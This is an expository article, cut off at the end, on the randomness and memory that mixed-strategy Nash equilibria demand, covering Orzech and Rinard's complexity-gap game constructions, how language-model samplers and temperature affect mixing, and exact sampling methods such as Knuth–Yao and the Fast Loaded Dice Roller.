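# Can AI agents with limited randomness play the mixed strategies that Nash equilibrium requires?

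## What does it take to play a mixed strategy?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player that chooses a single action with certainty plays a pure strategy. A player that plays a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action and randomly draws its move from that distribution. The actions with positive probability are the strategy's support.

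Matching pennies is the usual example of a game that requires mixing. Two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails in secret and then show their coins. Row wins a penny from Column if the coins match, and Column wins a penny from Row if they differ. This is a zero-sum game because the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose both players plan on heads. Column would do better with tails, but then Row would also prefer tails, Column would want to go back to heads, and so on. This cycle ends only when each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Every choice then earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium.

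Regret measures small departures from equilibrium. It is how much more a player would earn by switching to its best reply. Suppose Row shows heads 60 percent of the time while Column still mixes equally. Column could switch to tails every time, win 60 rounds in 100, and earn an average of 0.2 pennies a round instead of nothing, so its regret is 0.2. Row's regret is zero because every strategy earns it the same average against Column's equal mix, and its bias loses it money only if Column starts to exploit it. Strategies form an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε, so this pair is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.2. The exploitability of Row's strategy, meaning how much more an opponent can earn against it than at equilibrium, is also 0.2.

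### Each player's mix depends on the other's payoffs

A game with unequal payoffs shows what determines the probabilities more clearly than matching pennies, where the equal split can look like simple fairness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a family of such games, based on experiments that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. In the version below, each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

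| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row still wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column still wants to mismatch, but Row now has a large payoff in one cell. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. In equilibrium, a player can mix two actions only if both give the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would always play the better one. This indifference condition gives one equation per player.

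Column earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. The two are equal only when p = 1/2.

Row earns 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q from Top and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from Bottom. The two are equal only when q = 1/8.

Each player's probability therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's large prize is k instead of 8, Column plays Left with probability 1/k, while Row still plays Top with probability 1/2, whatever k is. In equilibrium, a larger prize on Top makes Column play Left less often, just enough that Top is no more attractive to Row than Bottom, although many people expect it to make Row play Top more often.

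At the equilibrium, Row earns 15/8 whether it plays Top, Bottom or any mix of the two, so it has no direct reason to get its own probabilities right. Its only reason is how Column would respond if Row got them wrong.

The same logic applies outside the laboratory. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models the US tax agency and a group of taxpayers who under-report their income whenever it pays. In the mixed equilibrium, the agency audits reports of low income just often enough to leave a potential evader indifferent between honesty and evasion. For a risk-neutral taxpayer, the audit probability equals the tax saved divided by the sum of the tax saved and the fine. With $1,000 of tax at stake and a fine of $3,000, the agency audits one such report in four. The cost of an audit determines the rate of evasion rather than the audit probability, because evasion must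 be just common enough to make an audit worth its cost.

*A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) gives another example, in which some shoppers know every store's price and others pick a store at random. If all stores charged the same price, one could cut it slightly and win all the informed shoppers. If that price were already the lowest that could ever cover costs, stores that split the market would lose money. In equilibrium, each store therefore draws a new price at random every week. The draw ranges over a whole interval, with no single price having positive probability, so a store that prices in whole cents can only approximate it.

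### What Nash's theorem takes for granted

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. The argument is short. Start with any combination of mixed strategies. For each action a of each player, compute the gain g(a) from switching to that action outright, and count a loss as zero. Then move the player's probabilities towards the actions that show a gain:

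new p(a) = (p(a) + g(a)) / (1 + sum of all the player's gains)

The division makes the probabilities add up to one again. The rule continuously maps every combination of mixed strategies to a combination of mixed strategies, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one combination unchanged. At that combination, every gain must be zero. Each player plays, with positive probability, some action whose payoff is no higher than the player's average. That action's gain is zero, so a positive gain on any other action would enlarge the denominator and reduce the first action's probability. Since no player has anything to gain, the combination is an equilibrium.

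Nash defined a mixed strategy as any set of non-negative numbers that add up to one, and his proof that an equilibrium exists uses all such strategies. The proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which fails for a space with holes because the fixed point may be at one of the missing points. In matching pennies, for example, if Row can play any distribution except (1/2, 1/2), the game has no equilibrium. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, therefore treat the freedom to play any mixed strategy as a substantial assumption about the players that needs its own examination.

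Nash's own paper shows how much the assumption can require of a player. It solves a simplified three-player poker game in which the deck has only high and low cards and each hand is a single card. In the game's only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. This number is irrational, so it can't be written exactly with finitely many digits. A player would have to store the formula and compute digits as needed. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, though writing these as fractions can still take a great many digits.

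### From a distribution to a move

To play Left with probability 1/8 in the game above, Column must find the distribution, store it, obtain random bits, and turn those bits into a move that Row cannot predict. An agent may manage some of these tasks and fail at others.

Finding the distribution took two linear equations in the 2×2 game, but it can be very hard in larger games. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that even finding an ε-equilibrium in general games is PPAD-complete when ε is below a certain constant. A fast method for finding one would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that are guaranteed to have a solution.

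The memory needed to store a mixed strategy depends on how precise its probabilities are. Column only has to store the numbers 1 and 7, which takes little memory. Orzech and Rinard point out that standard algorithms for exact sampling keep the numerators of all the probabilities in memory. They also constructed games in which one player's distribution is exponentially more complex than the other's.

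Besides storing the probabilities, a player needs random bits to act on them. Column can play Left with probability 1/8 by flipping a fair coin three times and choosing Left only if all three flips come up heads. No fixed number of flips gives a probability of exactly 1/3, but the player can flip twice, assign one of the four possible results to Left and two to the other action, and start again whenever the fourth comes up. Randomness is usually measured by entropy, the average unpredictability of a distribution, counted in fair coin flips. A distribution with little entropy can still take a lot of storage. The distribution (0.500001, 0.499999) has practically the same entropy as one fair flip, yet its numerators over a million, 500,001 and 499,999, take 19 binary digits each to write down, and the length grows without limit as the probabilities get closer to one half without reaching it.

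To play a mixed strategy, a player must choose moves in the right proportions and make each draw independent of anything the opponent can see. A player that alternates heads and tails in matching pennies has the right proportions but loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern. Computers normally draw moves using a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. Without the seed, no efficient observer can tell a good generator's output from random numbers. But the program is deterministic, so an opponent who has the seed and knows how many numbers the player has used can compute the next move in advance.

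Foster groups these jobs into selection, which is choosing the distribution to play, and implementation, which is producing moves that follow it. An agent can choose the correct distribution but fail to follow it, or faithfully follow the wrong one. An observer who sees only that the agent keeps losing may have trouble telling which happened.

### How a language model produces a move

Many current AI agents run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These agents act by writing, so a move in a game is a word such as "Left". The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the sampler, then picks the next token.

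*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes the sampler as a function with two inputs: the network's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 from an outside generator. These inputs fully determine the token, so the random number is the only source of chance. The two inputs can also be separated in practice. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating variations on student writing, records the random noise the sampler used, changes the text given to the model, and applies the same noise to the new scores.

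The software divides every score by a setting called the temperature, T, before it applies the softmax. A low T sharpens the distribution and a high T flattens it. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their probabilities are as follows.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
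|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Two further settings limit which tokens the model can draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either can reduce a rare action's probability to zero.

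A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a sampler picks one. Playing a mixed strategy requires both the right probabilities and a sampler that draws from them at random. Simmons gives the example of a model that assigns 0.51 to heads and 0.49 to tails. That is nearly a fair coin, but a sampler that always takes the most likely token will return heads every time. The opposite problem arises if a model assigns 0.98 to Right and 0.02 to Left in the game above. Even with perfect random numbers, it will play Right about 98% of the time, when equilibrium requires 87.5%.

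Changing the temperature only partly solves the problem. With two tokens, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 49 to 1 on Right become 7 to 1, which happens to be exactly the equilibrium mix. A model that started from different odds would need a different temperature, and no positive temperature would work for a model that favoured Left, because temperature doesn't change which of two tokens is more likely. The calculation also assumes that the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first makes a random draw at every token of its reasoning, and the probability of its final move is an average over all the possible lines of reasoning. By the time it writes the answer, its reasoning may have made one action almost certain.

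In experiments, Foster found that none of the six models studied could reliably follow stated probabilities without an outside source of random numbers. Equilibrium theory assumes that players can store, compute and draw from the distribution that equilibrium requires. Do its predictions still hold when an agent cannot do all three?

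## How much more complex can one player's equilibrium strategy be than the other's?

Orzech and Rinard measure the complexity C of a distribution by the lowest common denominator of its probabilities. The distribution (1/4, 3/4) has C = 4, and (25/100, 51/100, 24/100) has C = 100 because 25, 51 and 24 have no common factor greater than 1. A pure strategy has C = 1. A distribution with an irrational probability, such as the one in Nash's poker game, has infinite C.

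A player's capability is the largest C that it can represent. Since a game may have several equilibria, the capability a player needs is the smallest C among its equilibrium strategies. Orzech and Rinard call this minimum C₁ for player 1, who chooses the row, and C₂ for player 2, who chooses the column.

Games with two actions per player and whole-number payoffs have a short formula, provided they have no pure equilibrium. Let d₁ be how much more player 2 earns from its better reply than from its other action when player 1 plays Top, and let d₂ be the same difference when player 1 plays Bottom. Then

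C₁ = (d₁ + d₂) / gcd(d₁, d₂)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Swapping the players' roles gives C₂. In the earlier game with a prize of k, the two differences are 1 and 1 for Column and k − 1 and 1 for Row, so Row needs C = 2 and Column needs C = k.

A lopsided game is therefore easy to build with large payoffs, but not very interesting, because the large number in Column's strategy comes straight from Row's payoffs. If every payoff is 0 or 1, both differences in the formula equal 1, and both players need C = 2. Any further complexity requires more actions. Orzech and Rinard proved that with n actions per player and payoffs of only 0 and 1, one player's C can grow exponentially in n while the other's never exceeds n.

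### How large C can get

Suppose both players mix over all n of their actions. Player 2 must get the same payoff from each of its actions, which gives n linear equations. Player 1's probabilities must add up to one, which gives another. The unknowns are player 1's n probabilities and player 2's payoff.

Cramer's rule solves such a system by writing each unknown as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a number computed from a square table by multiplying and adding its entries, so whole-number payoffs give whole-number determinants. Every probability has the same determinant as its denominator, and C₁ can't be larger than that determinant.

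Determinants can be large, but not arbitrarily so. Hadamard proved in 1893 that if no entry of an m×m table exceeds M in absolute value, its determinant is at most M^m × m^(m/2). Orzech and Rinard use this inequality in a proof that also covers equilibria in which the players leave some actions out. Their upper bound is

C₁ ≤ (player 2's largest payoff)^n × 2^O(n log n)

where O(n log n) stands for something that is at most a constant times n log n once n is large. The same bound holds for C₂ with player 1's largest payoff. If payoffs grow no faster than some fixed power of n, the first factor is also 2^O(n log n), and so is the whole bound.

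For payoffs of 0 and 1, *Patience of Matrix Games* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2012) uses a sharper limit on the determinant, (n + 2)^((n+2)/2) / 2^(n+1), which is about 195 for n = 8. The paper applies it to zero-sum games, but the same determinant appears in any game in which both players mix all their actions, so no such 8×8 game can require a C above 195.

### Imitation games keep player 2's strategy simple

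To build a gap, Orzech and Rinard used imitation games, in which one player's strategy can stay simple however complicated the other's becomes. *Imitation games and computation* (McLennan and Tourky, 2010) defines these as two-player games in which both players choose from the same list of actions and one tries to match the other's choice. The imitator is player 2 in that paper, but Orzech and Rinard make it player 1, who earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Player 2's payoffs can be anything.

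Player 1's expected payoff from an action is then the probability that player 2 plays it. If player 1 mixes all n actions, they must all have the same expected payoff, so player 2 must play each with probability 1/n. This gives C₂ = n. Player 2's payoffs can be arbitrarily complex, because they affect only player 1's probabilities.

The condition that player 1 uses every action is necessary. Orzech and Rinard omit it in a lemma stating that player 2 always mixes equally over the actions it uses. Savani and von Stengel (2015), in *Unit Vector Games*, had already given a counterexample with three actions. Player 1 plays (1/2, 1/2, 0), and player 2 can play (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or any weighted average of the two, such as (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Player 2 can use the action that player 1 avoids, as long as it doesn't use it more than the others. This error doesn't affect the main results, because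 player 1 uses every action in the games used to prove them.

Pure equilibria are a more serious obstacle. Suppose player 2 earns 1 when both players choose action 5, and no payoff in the game exceeds 1. Then neither player can improve on (5, 5), so it is an equilibrium in which both have C = 1. Player 2's payoff matrix must therefore have only zeros on its diagonal.

This is why a 1997 construction by the mathematicians Noga Alon and Văn Vũ doesn't settle the question. They built matrices of 0s and 1s whose inverses have extremely large entries. An imitation game with such a matrix as player 2's payoffs has an equilibrium in which player 2 mixes equally and player 1 needs a C of roughly n^(n/2) / 4^n, which is close to the upper limit. But the same game also has many pure equilibria, so C₁ and C₂ are both 1.

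### Blocks of prime size

In their simpler construction, Orzech and Rinard use prime numbers to produce a large denominator. For each of the first few primes p, they take a (p + 1) × (p + 1) block of 1s with a single 0 in each row and column. They place these blocks corner to corner, with zeros everywhere else. They then shift the whole arrangement one column to the right and complete the square with a last row that has a single 1, in the first column. The shift puts zeros on the diagonal and so removes the pure equilibria.

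In equilibrium, player 1 gives every row in a block the same probability. Each column of the block for p contains p ones, so player 2's expected payoff from it is p times that probability. The expected payoff from the first column is the probability of the last row. All columns must have the same expected payoff, so each row in the block for p gets 1/p of the last row's probability.

The primes 2 and 3 give blocks of three and four actions, so the game has eight actions once the last row is in place. Player 1's equilibrium strategy is

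(3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6) / 23

and every column pays player 2 6/23. Player 1 needs C = 23 and player 2 needs C = 8. With the prime 5 as well, there are 14 actions and C₁ is 151. With 7 there are 22 actions and C₁ is 1,297.

These denominators cannot be reduced by cancelling, because the numerators have no common factor. The numerators are the product of all the primes and that product divided by each prime in turn. Dividing the product by a prime leaves a numerator which that prime does not divide, so no prime divides every numerator.

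However, the block for each prime p uses p + 1 actions and multiplies C₁ by only about p. The number of actions n is roughly the sum of the primes, while C₁ is roughly their product, so C₁ grows only about as fast as 2^√n, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### A game with eight actions and C = 34

A second construction produces a larger complexity gap per action. Player 2's 1s now lie in a narrow band, apart from a single 1 in column 1 of the last row. Row 1 has 1s in columns 2 and 3, and row 2 has them in columns 3 and 4. From row 3 to the second-last row, row i has 1s in columns i − 1, i + 1 and i + 2, except that the second-last row has no column i + 2. For n = 8, player 2's payoffs are as follows, with player 1's equilibrium probabilities on the left.

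| Player 1's action | Probability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/34 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/34 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/34 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/34 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4/34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 5/34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4/34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
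| 8 | 9/34 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 2 earns** | | 9/34 | 9/34 | 9/34 | 9/34 | 9/34 | 9/34 | 9/34 | 9/34 |

Column 3, for example, has 1s in rows 1, 2 and 4, which together have probability (6 + 2 + 1)/34 = 9/34. Every column gives player 2 this same expected payoff, so player 2 can't gain by changing its strategy. Player 2 plays each action with probability 1/8, so all of player 1's actions have the same expected payoff, 1/8. Player 1 needs C = 34 and player 2 needs C = 8.

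C₁ is the smallest C over all equilibria, so the result also requires that no simpler equilibrium exists. Let x₁ to x₈ be player 1's probabilities and v be player 2's highest payoff. Player 1 only plays actions that player 2 plays, and player 2 only plays actions that give it a payoff of v. So if player 1 plays action i with positive probability, column i gives player 2 a payoff of v.

Suppose first that x₁ is zero. If player 1 played action 2, column 2's payoff would have to be v. That payoff is x₁ + x₃, so x₃ would equal v. But then column 4's payoff, x₂ + x₃ + x₅, would be more than v, which is the highest payoff. So x₂ is also zero. The same reasoning eliminates action 3 and each later action in turn, leaving player 1 with nothing to play. Player 1 must therefore play action 1. Column 1's payoff must then be v, so x₈ = v.

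Similar contradictions show that player 1 plays each of the remaining actions as well, so all eight columns pay v. Let t stand for x₇. The columns then determine the other probabilities one at a time:

- Column 8 gives x₆ = v − t.
- Column 7 gives x₅ = t.
- Column 6 gives x₄ = v − 2t.
- Column 5 gives x₃ = 3t − v.
- Column 4 gives x₂ = 2v − 4t.
- Column 2 gives x₁ = 2v − 3t.

Column 3 must still yield v, so 5v − 9t = v, or t = 4v/9. Setting v = 9 gives the numerators in the table. Since player 1 uses all eight actions, player 2 must mix equally, and the game has no other equilibrium.

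### What happens as the game grows

In larger games of this kind, subtracting the equations for neighbouring columns gives a rule for working backwards from the last few numerators to the first:

x(m) = x(m + 2) − x(m + 3) + x(m + 4)

In the eight-action game, for instance, x₁ = x₃ − x₄ + x₅ = 3 − 1 + 4 = 6.

When each column's payoff is written over the common denominator, its numerator before any cancelling is the absolute value of the determinant of player 2's payoff matrix. For n = 8, 9, 10 and 11, this value is 9, 13, 19 and 28. Each later value is the sum of the previous one and the one three places back, so the next is 28 + 13 = 41. In the long run, each added action multiplies the determinant by about 1.4656, the real solution of r³ = r² + 1.

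The sum of the numerators, which becomes the denominator, is larger still. If the determinant is D, the payoffs of all n columns add up to nD. No row has more than three 1s, so this total counts each numerator at most three times, and the numerators add up to at least nD/3.

Solving the game for n from 8 to 15 gives the following values.

| Actions n | Sum of numerators | Factor that cancels | Player 1's C | Player 2's C |
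|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 | 1 | 34 | 8 |
| 9 | 53 | 1 | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | 83 | 1 | 83 | 10 |
| 11 | 131 | 1 | 131 | 11 |
| 12 | 207 | 1 | 207 | 12 |
| 13 | 324 | 12 | 27 | 13 |
| 14 | 504 | 4 | 126 | 14 |
| 15 | 779 | 1 | 779 | 15 |

At n = 13 the sum is 324, but 12 divides every numerator. The strategy reduces to (3, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 5)/27, which is simpler than the one in the eight-action game. If such cancellations kept happening, C₁ might not grow exponentially.

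Orzech and Rinard rule that out for most sizes with Euclid's algorithm, which finds a greatest common divisor by repeated division with remainder. All the numerators are whole-number combinations of the numerators for actions n − 1 and n − 4, so any factor common to those two is common to all. For n = 13 the two are 24 and 12, and the algorithm ends after one division. But as n grows, their ratio approaches an irrational number, about 2.148, so the algorithm can't keep ending after so few divisions. Every two divisions at least halve the numbers involved. The common factor is therefore exponentially smaller than the two numerators, and C₁ still grows exponentially. The proof allows exceptions, at sizes that become rarer as n increases.

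The sizes n = 3, 6 and 7 fail for a different reason, which is that one of player 1's probabilities is zero. For example, the seven-action game has an equilibrium in which player 1 plays (2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3)/10.

To cover the sizes that fail, Orzech and Rinard start from a smaller game and give each player dummy actions that are never worth playing. Player 2's dummy always gives it a payoff of 0, and some original action always gives it more. Player 1 gains from its dummy only when player 2 plays its own. The larger game therefore keeps the smaller game's equilibrium and has no others. Adding one dummy per player to the 12-action game gives a 13-action game with C₁ = 207 instead of 27. Player 2 still needs only C₂ = 12, so for games with dummies the theorem should have C₂ ≤ n, where Orzech and Rinard write C₂ = n.

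The gap grows quickly with n. At n = 100, player 1's numerators add up to about 6 × 10¹⁷ before any cancelling, while player 2 plays every action with probability 1/100.

Player 1's strategy is complex because only a very large denominator can express its probabilities exactly, not because it plays some actions only rarely. At n = 15 the numerators range from 24 to 129, and Orzech and Rinard prove that the ratio between the largest and smallest probability stays below a fixed limit however large n gets.

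### A still larger gap

2^(constant × n) grows more slowly than the upper bound, which has n log n in the exponent. Hansen and colleagues had already come closer to that bound for zero-sum games. They study a strategy's patience, which is one divided by its smallest positive probability. Patience is at most C, because the smallest positive fraction with denominator C is 1/C. When n is a power of two, they construct a game with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which player 1 needs a patience of at least about n^(n/2) / 2^n. The exponent of this number grows in proportion to n log n, as it does in the upper bound.

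These games don't have a simple strategy for player 2 built in, but Savani and von Stengel describe a way to turn any two-player game into an imitation game that does. It puts the actions of both original players into one list, and each player of the new game chooses from that list. Player 1 earns 1 for a match. Player 2 earns something only if one player names an original row and the other an original column:

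- If player 1 names the row, player 2 earns what the original column player would have earned.
- If player 1 names the column, player 2 earns what the original row player would have earned.

Take the earlier game with a prize of 8, where Row plays (1/2, 1/2) and Column plays (1/8, 7/8). The new list is Top, Bottom, Left, Right. In equilibrium, player 1 plays

(5, 5, 1, 7) / 18

and player 2 plays each action with probability 1/4. The two old strategies are both still there, since player 1 uses Top and Bottom equally often and Left and Right in a ratio of 1 to 7. The original players needed C = 2 and C = 8. The new player 1 needs C = 18 and the new player 2 only C = 4.

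Applying the same conversion to Hansen and colleagues' games widens Orzech and Rinard's gap. Player 1 then needs a C of 2^(constant × n log n), while player 2 needs only C = n. This result is in neither paper, but it follows from combining them. With payoffs this small, the upper bound rules out a larger C₁, except for a larger constant in the exponent.

### When the players' interests are opposed

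An imitation game is unusual because player 1 only wants to match player 2, whose goals need not conflict with that. Orzech and Rinard also constructed constant-sum versions of their games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and found that both players then need an exponential C.

In the eight-action version, player 2 keeps the payoffs in the table above, and player 1 earns 1 whenever player 2 earns 0. Player 1's equilibrium probabilities depend only on player 2's payoffs, so they are the same as before. Player 2, however, now has to make player 1 indifferent between the rows of that same matrix, and an equal mix no longer does so. Reflecting the matrix across the diagonal from bottom left to top right leaves it unchanged, so player 2's strategy is player 1's read backwards:

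(9, 4, 5, 4, 1, 3, 2, 6) / 34

Row 3, for example, has 1s in columns 2, 4 and 5, whose numerators are 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 9. Player 2 wins with probability 9/34 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 wins the rest of the time. Both players need C = 34. Making the prime-block game constant-sum has the same effect, and both players then need C = 23.

Hansen and colleagues describe an even simpler constant-sum game that requires more of both players. Player 1 wins on the main diagonal, on the diagonal just above it, and on every second diagonal below it, starting two below the main one. For n = 8, player 1's equilibrium strategy is

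(1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 8) / 41

and player 2's is the same list reversed. All but the last numerator are Fibonacci numbers in order. In general both players need C = 2F − 1, where F is the nth Fibonacci number, so C grows by a factor of about 1.618 per added action, faster than in Orzech and Rinard's games. The complexity also takes a different form. The rarest action has probability 1/C, so as the game grows a player almost never uses it, yet the equilibrium still requires it.

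Players with opposed interests can still need different values of C. Consider a zero-sum game in which player 2 earns 0 from Left and 2 from Right when player 1 plays Top, and 3 from Left and 1 from Right when player 1 plays Bottom. In equilibrium, player 1 plays each action with probability 1/2 and needs C = 2, while player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4 and needs C = 4. Changing the payoff of 2 to 1,000 and the payoff of 3 to 1,001 raises player 2's C to 2,000 and leaves player 1's at 2. In Orzech and Rinard's constant-sum games, both players need the same C because of the symmetry of the payoff matrix.

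## What does the gap cost in memory and random bits?

In the game with 100 actions, Player 1's denominator can reach about 6 × 10¹⁷. That number has 60 binary digits, so it fits in a single word of a 64-bit processor, the block of bits that the processor handles in one operation. Memory grows with the logarithm of C, so a C that is exponential in n takes a number of bits proportional to n.

### The strategy is about as large as the game

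A player that stores its strategy as a table must store every numerator. Orzech and Rinard show that player 1's numerators take on the order of n² bits in total, because there are n of them and none is much smaller than the rest. Each extra action increases the numerators by a factor of 1.4656, which adds 0.55 bits to each one. Player 2's numerators are all 1, so they take n bits in total. With 100 actions, player 1 stores about 5,300 bits and player 2 stores 100, so either table fits in a kilobyte.

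The exponential gap in C has therefore shrunk to a ratio of roughly n. The payoff matrix is larger than either strategy, so an agent that can hold the game in memory can also hold its strategy. Player 2's payoffs alone take n² bits, or 10,000 bits for 100 actions. In the eight-action game they take 64 bits, while player 1's numerators take 21 bits in total and player 2's take 8.

The same is nearly true of every game given as a table. With payoffs of 0 and 1, the upper bound on C limits each numerator to the order of n log n digits, so a whole strategy takes at most about log n times as much room as the matrix. Larger payoffs allow longer numerators, but they also take more room in the matrix. In the 2×2 game with a prize of k, Column's probability is 1/k, whose denominator has as many digits as the prize.

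The gap matters more for an agent that never stores the game, such as a small device that only draws from a strategy it receives. *Efficient Rejection Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range* (Draper and Saad, 2025) lists the largest denominators its sampler can handle without overflow. On an 8-bit processor using single words, the limit is 16, which is enough for player 2's denominator of 8 but not for player 1's 34. Double words raise the limit to 256, still too low for the 15-action game's denominator of 779. On a 64-bit processor, double words allow denominators up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, enough for the game with 100 actions.

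### Games with short rules and many actions

A game can be described by a circuit instead of a table. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) studies circuit games, where a Boolean circuit takes the binary codes of the chosen actions and outputs a player's payoff. Orzech and Rinard's games suit this format because player 2's payoff depends only on the difference between the two actions' numbers, except in the first column and the last row. A small circuit can compute that payoff for 2³⁰ actions, about a billion. Player 2 could then choose an action with 30 coin flips, while player 1's denominator would have some 590 million binary digits before any cancelling, and a table of player 1's numerators would take about 80 petabytes.

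Player 1 can avoid the table even here. *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees* (Saad and Lee, 2025) generates exact samplers from a program that computes cumulative probabilities, each of which is the probability of drawing a given action or any earlier one. *Online Random Sampling with Real Probabilities* (Draper, Harris and Saad, 2026) needs only a program that approximates these probabilities to any requested precision. Its sampler computes more digits only while the draw is still undecided, so its expected memory grows with the logarithm of the action's number rather than with the length of the denominator. Orzech and Rinard derive a closed formula for the sequence behind player 1's numerators, which makes such a program possible. Player 1 could therefore play its exact strategy with little memory on average, although an unlucky draw could need far more.

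This undercuts the argument that a player must store its coefficients to sample exactly, but only for strategies whose probabilities follow a pattern. *Sampling in Space Restricted Settings* (2014) notes that exact sampling from n arbitrary weights of w bits each takes at least nw bits of memory, because the sampler must distinguish every possible list of weights. In a huge game whose equilibrium probabilities follow no usable formula, the player would still need the full amount of memory.

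In Jotto, a word-guessing game, one player needs far more memory than the other to store a full strategy. The hider picks one of 2,833 five-letter words, so its mixed strategy is a list of 2,833 probabilities. The guesser must choose a guess for every set of words that might still be possible, and there are 2²⁸³³ such sets, or about 10⁸⁵³. Always guessing in the same way doesn't solve the problem, because the hider can exploit it. *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (Ganzfried, 2011) reports that a natural deterministic guesser always needs nine guesses for "amped", so a hider who knows this can pick that word every time. Ganzfried instead kept a compact set of data from which an algorithm computes each guess when it is needed. The resulting strategies only approximate an equilibrium, but the guesser can play its strategy without storing it in full.

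Near-optimal strategies can be small even when an optimal one is too large to write out. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that in a zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a player can come within ε of its guaranteed payoff by choosing uniformly from a list of k pure strategies, where

k ≥ ln(number of opponent's actions) / 2ε²

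This follows from drawing a list of k actions at random from the optimal mix. Against any one reply by the opponent, the chance that the list does worse than the optimum by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). When k exceeds the threshold, these chances add up to less than 1 over all the replies, so at least one list must come within ε of the optimum against every reply. For an opponent with 2¹⁰⁰ actions and ε = 0.05, about 13,900 entries are enough. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) uses this result to avoid representing mixtures over exponentially many pure strategies.

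In games that move between states, writing down a strategy can also take much more space than describing the game. In a concurrent reachability game, both players act at once in each state, and one of them tries to reach a target. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) gives upper bounds on patience, the inverse of the smallest nonzero probability in a strategy, that are doubly exponential in the number of states. These bounds allow probabilities that take exponentially many bits to write out, even when the payoff tables are small.

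### A complex strategy can contain less randomness

Drawing a move also uses random bits, and C is a poor guide to how many. In the eight-action game, Player 1's distribution has an entropy of 2.78 bits, while Player 2's equal mix has 3 bits, the most that eight actions allow. Player 1's strategy is more predictable despite being more complex, because Player 1 plays action 8 more than a quarter of the time and action 4 only once in 34.

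In 1976 Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao found the method for drawing a move from a mixed strategy that uses the fewest coin flips on average. That average is at least the strategy's entropy H, in bits, and less than H + 2. With 100 actions, H is at most 6.64, so either player can draw a move with fewer than 8.7 flips on average, however large its C.

For a single draw, however, entropy alone wrongly ranks the players by how many coin flips they need. By the Knuth–Yao formula, player 1 in the eight-action game needs 66/17 flips on average, or about 3.88, while player 2 needs exactly 3. Three flips have eight equally likely results, one for each of player 2's actions. Player 1's probabilities have a denominator of 34, which isn't a power of 2, so the sampler has to flip more often and waste some of the randomness.

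### Three ways to draw Left with probability 1/5

If the prize in the 2×2 game is 5, Column must play Left with probability 1/5 and Right with probability 4/5. Since 5 is not a power of two, Column again needs a method that can start over.

The simplest approach is a form of inversion, which divides a range of numbers among the actions. Column flips a coin three times and reads the result as a number from 0 to 7. It plays Left on 0 and Right on 1 to 4, and starts again on 5, 6 or 7. Each attempt succeeds with probability 5/8, so Column needs 3 × 8/5 = 4.8 flips on average.

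Saad, Freer and colleagues (2020), in *The Fast Loaded Dice Roller*, keep the same eighths but stop flipping as soon as the result is clear:

1. Flip once. On heads, play Right.
2. On tails, flip again. If this flip is heads, start over.
3. On a second tails, flip a third time. Play Left on heads and start over on tails.

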